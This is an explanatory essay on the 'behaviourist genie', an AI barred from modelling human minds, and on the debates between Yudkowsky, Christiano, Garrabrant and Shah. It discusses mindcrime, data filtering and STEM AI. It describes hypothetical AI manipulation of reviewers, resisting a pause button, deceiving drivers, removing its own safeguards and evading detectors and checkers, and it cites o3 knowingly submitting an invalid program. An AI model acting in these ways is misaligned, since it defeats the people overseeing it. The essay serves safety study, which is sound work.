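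He hoped that such an AI could still be extremely good with materials and machines. It might predict how proteins fold, build nanotechnology or invent a better paint, and he thought some jobs like these could be large enough to change humanity's prospects. It would be poor at negotiating, teaching or anything else that depends on what people think.

### Models of people that might be people

Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases in which an AI's thinking does moral harm in itself, for example because its calculations contain beings that suffer. In his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explained how this could happen by accident. Astronomers learned to predict the planets by calculating where a simplified version of each would be from moment to moment. To predict a woman just as accurately, an AI might run a simplified version of her. If that version was detailed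 enough to predict what she says about her feelings, it might have feelings too. Switching it off could then matter morally, even if it was a different person from her or less conscious than she is.

An AI may consider many hypotheses about each person, so it could run an enormous number of models. With 1,000 hypotheses for each of eight billion people, it would run eight trillion models and discard most of them. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that even dull tasks can involve other minds, since reading the instructions for a toaster oven means working out what their writer intended. It also lists three sources of mindcrime that don't involve modelling humans: the AI might imagine alien civilisations in detail, contain conscious subsystems, or run conscious models of AIs it could become.

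Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows whether an efficient AI would avoid simulating particular people. It would be very convenient if the AI worked only with probabilities, as a weather forecaster works with pressure and temperature instead of individual molecules. But a part of the model that stands for an average is still a working part, and the whole might still be conscious. This is a worry only if a computation can be conscious at all, which philosophers dispute. But with eight trillion models, even a one in 1,000 chance that they are all people gives an expected eight billion people, so a careful designer could not ignore the possibility.

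The designer could ask a capable AI which computations are people, but according to Arbital, the AI might have to commit mindcrime to find out, particularly if the question is what people would conclude after thinking about consciousness for a thousand years. Christiano thought the AI would need to know much less. It would only have to flag anything that might be mindcrime, clear most of the useful computations, and ask a person about doubtful cases. With even a basic understanding of Yudkowsky's views, it would know that he would object to a literal simulation of himself.

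Yudkowsky replied that answering such questions reliably would require abilities close to those of a fully safe AI. Language models can now discuss his likely objections, though nobody set out to simulate him, which favours Christiano on the easy cases. The hard cases are those where people themselves don't know what to answer.

### Manipulating the people in charge

An AI can have a reason to steer its user towards easier instructions, and a detailed model of the user can help it do so. Suppose it can describe a plan in 1,000 ways, and the user would accept the plan half of the time on average. If the AI models the user well, it might find a description that he would accept 95 per cent of the time. If its model is crude and predicts 50 per cent for every description, it has no basis for choosing a misleading one.

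*Thoughts on Human Models*, a post calling for more research on AIs that don't model people, adds that a good model of people makes it harder to check the AI's work. Its example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. People test the AI on an invented city, and the design looks good to them. This result is less reassuring if the AI knew what looks good to people.

To put numbers on this, suppose half of the AI's designs are good and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows only about transport, its bad designs have flaws of every kind, and reviewers might approve just 10 per cent of them. An approved design is then good with probability

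0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent.

If the AI also models its reviewers and favours flaws that they overlook, they might approve 80 per cent of its bad designs. The probability then falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53 per cent.

Keeping the AI ignorant of its reviewers doesn't remove the problem completely. Designers who keep rebuilding the AI until its work passes are also selecting for work that fools them. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that this selection pressure is weaker, because it applies only when somebody rebuilds the AI, not every time the AI compares two plans.

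Knowledge of people could also make a programming error much worse. If a mistake reversed the sign of its goal, an AI that knew precisely what people valued would know how to produce what they most wanted to avoid. The same mistake would make an AI that knew only about puzzles bad at solving them.

### Distant superintelligences and self-improvement

Yudkowsky's strangest reason for the restriction is that an AI that models minds could end up serving a superintelligence that may not exist. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies them as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. It then considers that a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might be running copies of it and feeding them the same keystrokes. If it believes that there are 999,999 copies and one original, and that it is equally likely to be any of them, it gives itself a one in a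 million chance of being the original on Earth. It concludes that the superintelligence is probably causing its keystrokes, so it tries to do what the superintelligence wants.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* says that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so this can happen without any signal arriving from space. The superintelligence would have a motive, since running the copies might take few resources compared with what it would gain from controlling a distant AI and everything that AI could reach.

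Yudkowsky therefore wanted any AI short of a full sovereign to avoid thinking about such beings. Christiano thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from having an idea that humans had already had. He expected ordinary learning to help, because an AI that had acted a hundred times on the belief that it was in a simulation, and been wrong each time, should conclude that it was not in one. Yudkowsky answered that if the superintelligence really did run the copies, the belief might be true of most of them, so a method that corrects only false beliefs might not remove it.

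This is the most speculative of the four dangers, because it requires the AI to care about the causes of its inputs, to think that such superintelligences are likely, and to count itself as equally likely to be any copy. Excluding it may also reduce the AI's predictive accuracy the least. We see no aliens, so an AI that never considers them should predict everything else about as well as before.

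The last danger is that an AI that understands how minds work could redesign its own and quickly become much more capable than its makers expected. Yudkowsky claimed only that the restriction would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". That caution seems right, because an AI with no theory of minds could still improve by acquiring more computers, or by trying small changes to its code and keeping those that help.

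### Two ways to build one

Yudkowsky outlined two kinds of design. One is a flexible AI that monitors its own thinking and switches to an approved model when a problem starts to involve minds. The other, which he called a known-algorithm non-self-improving AI, runs algorithms that people understand and does not rewrite itself.

| | AI that detects mind-modelling | AI with known algorithms |
|---|---|---|
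| May it modify itself? | Possibly | No |
| What keeps it from modelling minds | It notices that a problem is turning into one about minds and uses an approved model | Its makers never give it much ability to model minds |
| What its makers need | Tests that clear computations as not being people; a safe class of human models; a reliable detector; an exclusion that survives self-modification | Full knowledge of its algorithms; constant monitoring; a way to stop it building something else that models minds |

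The detector would have to work on problems that don't appear to be about people. Suppose the genie has to predict when a street will be full of parked cars. It can average last month's counts without modelling minds. It could do better by learning that the drivers leave for work at eight, and better still by inferring that some of them are tired of the car park near the station. Somewhere between the first method and the last it begins to model minds, and the detector has to flag this every time. Predicting the price of paint or the flow of traffic raises the same difficulty, because people affect both.

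The genie also has to take orders from somebody. Yudkowsky suggested that its programmers might be an exception, and that the genie could have a richer model of them that covers some of their intentions but is not good enough to let it manipulate them. Nobody has shown that such a model is possible.

A known-algorithm AI avoids much of this, since its makers know what kinds of model it uses. LessWrong describes one that runs on a very large computing cluster, using algorithms similar to deep learning, while people continuously monitor the problems it is working on. They could approve each new subject before the AI began to study it, and never approve the psychology of programmers.

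The monitoring could take a lot of people. Yudkowsky mentions an AI that tries to open a new area of human-modelling once per second, which would be 86,400 requests a day. Elsewhere he assumed that ten people would make 440 checks a day between them. At that rate, examining every request would take almost 2,000 people, so it would clearly be better if the AI did not keep trying.

Fixed algorithms don't guarantee fixed abilities either. People can't rewrite their brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from how they do it naturally. An AI that would predict better with a model of its programmers might likewise build a separate machine to hold one. Fixing the algorithms also means giving up whatever the AI could have gained by improving itself, and Yudkowsky didn't know whether such an AI could be the first to reach an important level of capability.

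### Proving that a computation is not a person

A flexible AI needs a test for mindcrime that it can apply to its own hypotheses. Yudkowsky proposed a nonperson predicate, which examines a program and gives one of two answers, "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It must satisfy one condition for every program x:

if N(x) = "definitely not a person", then x is not a person.

The test can return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, so its designer doesn't need a complete theory of consciousness. The designer can also combine several tests, because a program is safe to run if any one of them clears it. A simple test might clear calculations about planets almost instantly, with a subtler one used for models of people.

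A test that always answered "don't know" would satisfy the condition but be useless. Yudkowsky writes in *Nonperson predicate* that the test has to pass enough computations to build a capable AI out of them. The flexible design needs to test the AI's hypotheses about the world and any changes it might make to itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial nonperson predicates.

Approving whole categories of program is risky. Even a model of gravity could contain a person, because a sufficiently large system of orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer that runs one. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance. It becomes more likely if the AI is searching hard for accurate predictions of people and the test blocks every direct way of making them, because the nearest unblocked strategy may be to run a person disguised as something else. A reader of Arbital noticed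 that the test itself must also avoid creating a person. A test that ran a program and asked whether it felt conscious would already have created any person it was meant to detect.

The behaviourist genie makes part of this easier because its makers don't have to classify every possible model of a human. They can approve a few that are obviously safe, such as a table of walking speeds, which hardly anybody would think was a person. But they then depend more heavily on the detector, and on the genie keeping to the approved models.

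### Not wanting to know

Yudkowsky uses the term "epistemic exclusion" for preventing an AI from modelling some part of reality, or limiting it to crude models of that part. According to LessWrong's *epistemic exclusion*, nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that the AI would preserve if it could rewrite itself. The main difficulty is that facts are connected to one another.

Suppose you want an AI to be good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. It sees that your electricity meter speeds up for ten minutes every half hour. To predict the meter, it adds a variable for something that uses 100 watts on that schedule. It has now modelled your freezer without calling it a freezer or placing it in the basement. An AI that wasn't allowed to model its programmer could similarly model her through a variable that predicts when she will press the button. The elaborate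 list of strawberry properties amounted to a model of the labeller in the same way.

The problem exists in mathematics too. An AI that must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding its digits, because they add up to 9, which means 333 is divisible by 9. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111, because the answer is 333.

A practical exclusion might not need to be so complete. If the purpose is to prevent manipulation, the genie can know that its programmer presses the button more often in the morning, as long as it can't work out what to say to manipulate her. The exclusion then only has to limit how accurate and detailed the genie's model of her is, and some loss of accuracy elsewhere would be acceptable.

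The block on modelling minds also has to last. An AI that has the goal of predicting accurately has a reason to remove anything that makes its predictions less accurate. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that reads science fiction about a hidden intelligence and notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences. It suspects that one of them planted the block, and feels obliged to remove it to make sure that its creators are who they seem to be. The post gives only this one scenario, and its author acknowledges that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

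However, an AI doesn't need to suspect aliens to remove a block. It would do so if the block got in the way of its task and it had no reason of its own to keep the block. Giving the AI such a reason is very similar to making it want to keep a working off switch, so this part of the design requires much of the corrigibility that the restriction might seem to replace. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a behaviourist genie would still require most of the theory of genies and corrigibility, and claimed only that the restriction might make a safe genie significantly easier to build.

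A later text, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reposts a list of design principles from a work of fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote. The list includes behaviourism as one of many safeguards, along with mild optimisation, low impact and abortable plans. A related principle, domaining, is that the AI should think about separate subjects separately, so that it never consults its models of its operators while designing a molecular tool.

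### Christiano's objections

In a comment on Yudkowsky's description of the genie, Christiano said he could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this was too unlikely to be worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained. He gave two reasons.

He thought people would not give up so much usefulness for safety. They might if one very well-coordinated group, or a very well-coordinated world, controlled the technology and every more reasonable approach had failed, but he considered that combination improbable. *Thoughts on Human Models* favours research on AIs that don't model people, yet it supports his view by admitting that it isn't obvious how to use one. Somebody would have to specify each job without relying on an understanding of people, and even a transport system exists for people to travel on. The owners of an AI that could manufacture anything atom by atom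 would still have to work out what would make the future better.

Yudkowsky agreed that the restriction was very severe. He noted that it would rule out obvious ways of making progress on value identification, even for limited orders, because the genie couldn't study its user to learn what they meant. It would also rule out any supervision method that requires the genie to understand its supervisors.

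Christiano's prediction about what people would accept has held up well, since the most widely used AIs are now language models, which are useful largely because they understand what people say. But the prediction applies best to general assistants. A laboratory designing a new enzyme may lose very little by using a system that has no model of human psychology.

His other objection was that the restriction would not make control much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only as long as it didn't think about them. He called that a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm in some other way, since an AI that would manipulate its programmers if it knew how is already working against them.

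This objection is persuasive against relying on the restriction alone, but less so against using it as an extra safeguard. Programmers may wrongly think they have removed the AI's motive to manipulate, and an AI that didn't model them would then do less harm while they found the mistake. The objection also doesn't obviously cover mindcrime, which an AI could commit without working against anyone. Christiano would reply that an AI with good motives would avoid kinds of thinking that its users dislike, if it could recognise them.

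### Withholding knowledge from a trained model

Language models start from the opposite position to a behaviourist genie, because they learn by predicting what people have written. Predicting the next line of a quarrel is easier if you know what each person believes and wants. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual world would be significantly less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

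In the nearest experiments, researchers withheld dangerous biology instead of psychology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from their language models' training data. The models then scored low on tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, while their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments).

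Developers can also suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, but this is much easier to reverse than filtering the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after the main training. It also describes a new experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but predicted other proteins as well as before.

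The loss was greater in the larger models. That is encouraging for the known-algorithm route, because larger models might have been better at working out the missing subject from the proteins they had seen. The experiment also shows that a model trained on no human writing can learn something useful about the material world, though only in one narrow field.

Resisting 300 million tokens of training text is much less impressive for an AI that keeps learning while it works. That is about 225 million words, at three quarters of a word per token. The genie would hear that many in 15 days if 1,000 people each spoke 15,000 words a day near its microphones. It might relearn about people faster or more slowly than a model relearns biology, but a genie that paints cars in the street can't avoid the data.

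Information about minds is also much harder to filter out than information about viruses. Almost anything a person writes contains some evidence of what they believed and wanted. Even the order of chapters in a chemistry textbook reflects what the author thought students would find difficult. A strict filter might leave little except measurements, formal proofs and simulated physics, and a genie trained on those would have trouble understanding an instruction in English.

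*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps unwanted knowledge in one part of the network so that developers can remove it later. The developers divide the model's parameters into a set to keep and a set to delete. When the model trains on an example of the unwanted subject, only the set to delete can change. When it trains on an ordinary example, the method temporarily sets the parameters in that set to zero, so that the model learns to do without them. After training, the developers set them to zero permanently.

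A method like this might let developers make two versions of the same AI, one with the removable part and one without it. That would suit an idea Yudkowsky noted in Arbital's *List* of alignment topics, in which an AI's plan checker can model humans but its planner can't. The checker could then flag that people would object to poisonous paint, while the planner would have too little information about people to find a poison they wouldn't notice. But developers would have to decide in advance which training examples were about minds, and the planner could still learn about people from the checker's answers.

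## Whether the behaviourist genie would avoid each failure

An AI needs a detailed model of a person when its plan depends on what that person will believe or decide. Restricting such models should therefore prevent a failure only if the bad option requires one. The restriction should make a failure more likely if the AI would have used a model to avoid doing something people hate. Yudkowsky did not apply this test to his own cases, so the conclusions below are inferences from the definition of the behaviourist genie. They compare the behaviourist genie with an otherwise identical one that may model people, and they assume that the restriction holds.

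| Case | Bad option | Does it require a detailed model of minds? | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Encrypt a regular signal, then reveal the key | No | Unchanged |
| Smiles | Make molecular smileys | No | Unchanged |
| Cauldron | Flood the workshop or lock everyone out | No | Unchanged |
| Coding tests | Store the expected answers | No | Unchanged |
| Pink cars | Make tiny pink cars without end | No | Unchanged |
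| Pink cars | Deceive people about side effects | Usually | Reduced |
| Pink cars | Use poisonous paint | No, but foreseeing the objection does | Worse |
| Pause | Persuade the operator not to press the button | Yes | Removed |
| Pause | Block the way to the button | No | Unchanged |
| Pause | Stop the wrong thing after an unclear order | No, but understanding the order does | Worse |

### Options that need no psychology

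Making ciphers, carbon smileys and self-copying water carriers is an engineering problem, and the behaviourist genie is meant to be good at engineering. The restriction on modelling minds might even make the smile case slightly worse. Hibbard wanted his machine to value happiness, but a genie that can't represent happiness needs a goal about something visible, such as faces.

Deception is harder to classify, because an AI can keep people from noticing a side effect without telling them anything. It needs to know a lot about a car's owner to invent a story about the paint fumes that he will believe, but very little to spray at night or put a fence around the damage.

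A behaviourist genie could also interfere with its pause button without modelling minds. If it loses points when the button is pressed, it could work out from a crude rule, such as "people who come within a metre of the button press it one time in ten", that locking the door would help. In Yudkowsky's story, the Outcome Pump drops a beam on its owner even though it has no mind and no model of his. The restriction would stop the genie from talking its operator out of pressing the button, but not from locking him out of the room. That is still an improvement, because he is more likely to notice a locked door than a misleading argument.

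Because a behaviourist genie can't model the person labelling its strawberries, it is less likely to learn "whatever makes her press the button" in place of "strawberry". But the button is a physical object, so the genie could still learn a goal about the button's position.

### What the genie could no longer work out

The behaviourist genie does worse on the poisonous paint only in comparison with a genie that would have acted on what it knew about people. When METR questioned o3 about its impossibly fast program, the model said that the plan went against the user's intention, and it submitted the program anyway. Removing its knowledge of that intention would have made little difference. But if a genie did act on its user's likely objections, making it behaviourist would remove its way of predicting them.

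The designer could replace some of those predictions with physical rules. Poisoning is a physical process, so a genie that does not model minds can understand it and obey a limit on how much of a toxin anyone absorbs. But the genie could not add rules itself. It would have no reason to ask before painting fire engines, which drivers recognise by their colour, or a hearse on its way to a funeral.

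An unclear order to pause has the same problem. If an operator shouts "pause" while one sprayer is leaking and a thousand others are working, he might mean the leaking sprayer or the whole job. A person would guess from where he was looking and how alarmed he sounded. The genie's makers have to fix the meaning of "pause" in advance, and the safest choice would often stop more than the operator wanted.

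The genie would also lack much of the reason the robot has to wait in the off-switch game. The approved models might include an estimate of how often the person at the switch makes mistakes, since that is a single number. But without hypotheses about what the person wants, the genie can't treat a press of the switch as evidence about its plan. It would need some other reason to obey, such as a score that puts obedience above the task.

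Finally, the genie needs much more supervision. It can't predict its user's answers as Christiano's pseudo-genie does, so the same ten people could supervise only 440 of its decisions a day instead of 44,000.

### Traffic data and hidden drivers

The verdicts so far assume that the restriction holds. But the restriction is itself a specification that somebody has to write, and a capable AI may satisfy it in an unwanted way. According to Arbital, the detector should catch even models of things that humans only partly affect. An invented extension of the parked-car example shows how much this requires.

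Parked cars are easier to paint than moving ones, so the genie needs to predict how many cars will be parked on a street. Its designer allows it to use any model whose parts stand for cars, streets, signs, the weather or the time. The genie tries four models.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The street's average count for each hour | 12 cars |
| The same, plus the weather and the count an hour earlier | 8 cars |
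| The same, plus the times at which each car usually moves | 5 cars |
| The same, plus 20 adjustable numbers for each car | 3 cars |

All four models pass the designer's test. The genie chooses the 20 numbers only because they make its predictions more accurate, and nothing labels them as facts about drivers.

Suppose a sign near the station shows how many spaces are free in the car park. The seventh number for a car goes up when the car passes the sign and the sign shows free spaces. One morning the sign is broken and shows 50 free spaces although the car park is full. The seventh number still goes up, and the car drives to the station. The number therefore tracks the driver's belief, which is false that morning, rather than the state of the car park.

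The genie can now plan with this number. To get more cars onto the street where its sprayers are waiting, it changes a sign to read "full", because it has calculated that this will lower the seventh number and send cars there. This deceives several hundred drivers, even though the genie reasoned only about cars and signs.

A better detector might catch this model, but the genie's search can still favour models that the detector misses. Suppose the genie considers a million models, 1,000 of which represent drivers' beliefs, and the detector catches 99.9 per cent of those, leaving one. If the genie picked at random from the models that passed, it would almost never pick that one. But it keeps the most accurate model, and representing beliefs may be what makes this one accurate. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, applied to the genie's predictions instead of its plans.

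The designer could train a second program to extract facts about people from the genie's internal calculations, and keep retraining the genie until the second program failed. This method works well for a randomly chosen password, which the second program could get only from the genie, but poorly for facts about human nature. If the second program already contains the fact that drivers dislike walking, its correct answers don't show that the genie contains it too. If the designer keeps such facts out of the second program and trains it only briefly, the genie may still contain them in a form that the second program can't extract.

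In 2021 Christiano called his broader worry about such plans "security through obscurity", because the plans depend on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly capable system. He granted that a moderate leak might do no harm, but said it would make him uncomfortable.

Removing the genie's reason to look for forbidden models would be more promising. If a forecast within ten cars is good enough, the genie can stop at the second model in the table. The restriction would then depend on mild optimisation every time the genie chooses how to predict something.

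### Safeguards the genie would still need

Mild optimisation would also prevent the floods and the endless pink cars, which the restriction on modelling minds does not. The other safeguards would have to work without detailed knowledge of people, and some would do this better than others.

Conservative concepts suit a behaviourist genie well, because they can exclude poisonous paint without requiring the genie to know who would object. They would probably also exclude the fire engines if every example showed a private car, but the genie would then leave the job unfinished.

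The restriction has a mixed effect on low impact. In the earlier example, hiding the paint scored 85 and painting openly scored only 60, because people's reactions added 30 points to the penalty for painting openly. A behaviourist genie can't foresee those reactions, so it would give open painting 100 − 10 = 90 points. It would therefore prefer open painting to hiding the paint, which would still score 85 because tampering with people's eyes is a physical change the genie can measure.

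However, the genie would also fail to predict reactions that matter. If a cloud of sprayers appeared over a city without warning and thousands of people were hurt in the panic, the genie would have predicted the same penalty of 10. A related difficulty, raised in *Thoughts on Human Models*, is that impact measures are most useful for AIs acting directly in the world, and those AIs are likely to need models of people.

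Human reviewers would have to catch the panic and anything else the genie can't foresee. Because the genie doesn't model its reviewers' minds, their approval would be stronger evidence, but the genie would also be poor at explaining its plans, since it wouldn't know which details a reviewer had misunderstood. For example, reviewers might receive an accurate plan for a factory and overlook a critical valve.

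The genie also needs a stop mechanism that works on every machine it has started. Machines that shut down unless they keep receiving a signal would work, because they don't need to model the person sending it. The genie must also be unable to build a subagent that models minds for it. Arbital suggests that, for an AI with known algorithms, this might be part of a general effort to prevent self-modification and the creation of subagents.

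The restriction is mainly useful as insurance in case one of these safeguards fails. If they all worked perfectly, it would add little except protection against mindcrime. Arbital concedes that another kind of genie might be easier to build, and that finding a class of models that is useful but not dangerous might be very hard. The fictional principles in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* come with a warning against building even a limited AI "just in case", whatever its safeguards.

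### A checker that models people and a planner that does not

Splitting the AI into a planner and a checker seems to restore the missing predictions. With poisonous paint, for example, the checker would supply the objection that the planner can't foresee. Yudkowsky mentioned the idea but didn't work it out, so its strengths and weaknesses have to be inferred.

The main danger is that the planner can keep trying. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that submits one harmful plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it through. If it submits 1,000 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is

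1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

This can happen even if the planner does not understand people or remember its earlier attempts. If it remembers them, it will do better than chance, because each refusal contains some information about what people object to. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The planner could gradually build a model of its reviewers from the checker's answers, much as the traffic forecast came to include a model of drivers.

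A limit on resubmissions would reduce both problems. If the planner gets ten attempts before the job goes to a human engineer, and it keeps no record of refusals, the chance that a harmful plan passes is at most about 1 per cent. If all ten are refused, the engineer could change the task or add a rule. But repeated adjustments would also slowly select for plans that fool the checker.

Some of the dangers move to the checker. It models people in detail, so it might commit mindcrime, although it only has to consider them in connection with the plans it receives. If it explains its verdicts to the operators, it could manipulate them, so its makers might limit it to three answers: pass, refuse, or ask a person. They would also have to train it carefully, because a checker rewarded whenever people are pleased with a finished job has a reason to pass plans whose faults they won't discover.

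Even so, the split seems safer than a single genie that predicts its user's approval, if few plans go back for another try. It would separate the search for plans from the knowledge of people's blind spots, and developers could see and limit everything that passed between the two parts. It is still unclear whether the checker could understand a plan that was beyond any human engineer.

### The wider case against modelling people

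Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published *Thoughts on Human Models* in 2019, when safety researchers were mostly trying to base an AI's goals on what people say, do or approve of.

Their post distinguishes what people would want after reflection from the methods they use to judge a result, such as seeking a reviewer's approval. A model of people captures those methods. The post compares an AI that has such a model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's mark rises, it becomes weaker evidence of how well he knows the subject.

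They also argue that designs close to the intended one should be safe, because the first very capable AI may differ slightly from its design through bugs or its makers' confusion. An AI that predicts people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them. An AI that cares about people's values also gives outsiders something to threaten. Finally, they see a small added risk that an AI that predicts people who pursue goals may end up running a subsystem that pursues goals of its own.

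The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah agreed about manipulation but rejected most of the rest. He thought independent checking mattered far less than getting the AI's training right. He also pointed out that an AI whose transport plans suit people must already have some information about what people like. Finally, he argued that an AI that had learned what its owners wanted would know to consult them before giving in to a blackmailer's threats. This last argument assumes that the training succeeded, while Kumar and Garrabrant were mainly asking what happens if it goes slightly wrong.

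Besides the problem of specifying jobs, *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions other difficulties with avoiding models of humans. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains some information about the people who wrote it, and some kinds of work may be easiest for an AI that reasons as people do.

Garrabrant later admitted he had no good answer when people asked what to do instead. He offered one deliberately unrealistic plan. An AI that knows nothing about people would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and the AI's makers would use that computer to run a safer but enormously wasteful program.

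### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a more practical version in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it did not model anything else. The AI might predict how proteins fold or design nanotechnology, and it would be much worse at tricking people than an AI that modelled human minds.

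Hubinger did not think the training data alone would make the model safe. He expected the best possible STEM AI to have instrumental goals that conflicted with people's interests, and hoped that ignorance of people would make such goals easier to prevent in practice. He also recognised that a model that thought only about STEM could still create another model that thought about other things.

Hubinger's most distinctive objection was that a STEM AI could not help to align the next AI, because that work requires thinking about people. It could therefore produce powerful new technology, including better ways of building AI, without making the resulting AIs any safer. Its makers could use it on projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he doubted how far this would work.

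Garrabrant and Shah debated the idea in 2021, by which time Garrabrant had changed his main argument. He thought it would be very hard to distinguish an AI that models people for a good reason from one that models them to manipulate them. It might be much easier to distinguish an AI that is thinking about transistors from one that is thinking about people at all. Developers could then stop any thinking about people, even if some of it was harmless.

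Shah replied that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its job, since a physics AI needs to know little about them and a marketing AI needs to know a lot. Garrabrant answered that human supervision also matters if people judge how the AI reasons and not only its results, because the AI can learn about people from those judgements. Shah agreed, and his rough guess was that such supervision might multiply what a physics AI learns about people by ten but add only 1 per cent for a marketing AI.

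Avoiding that supervision has its own risk, because an AI that people don't teach to reason has to discover how through long trial and error, and what it discovers may be very hard to understand. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different to compare with confidence, so he studied both. Shah thought the approach with human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Shah and Garrabrant agreed more closely about the level of capability at which a STEM AI would be safest. Shah thought it might be less risky than the alternative if it was somewhat more capable than people, but more frightening if vastly more capable. An AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on a STEM AI forever. A listener asked whether an AI that reasoned about agents in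 general might attack whoever was running it, without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found that worrying too, and did not know whether a very capable AI could avoid thinking about agents.

Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as evidence that an AI can do superhuman science in a narrow field without modelling people. He would have bet against training such an AI to reason well about science in general. Garrabrant's argument also depends on the field, because his boundary is clear only where people have little effect on what the AI has to predict. If a chemist asked a behaviourist genie for a better pink paint, a monitor would have a fair chance of noticing the genie starting to think about drivers. But if the genie had to find the cars and paint them in the street, nearly everything it predicted would depend on people's decisions.
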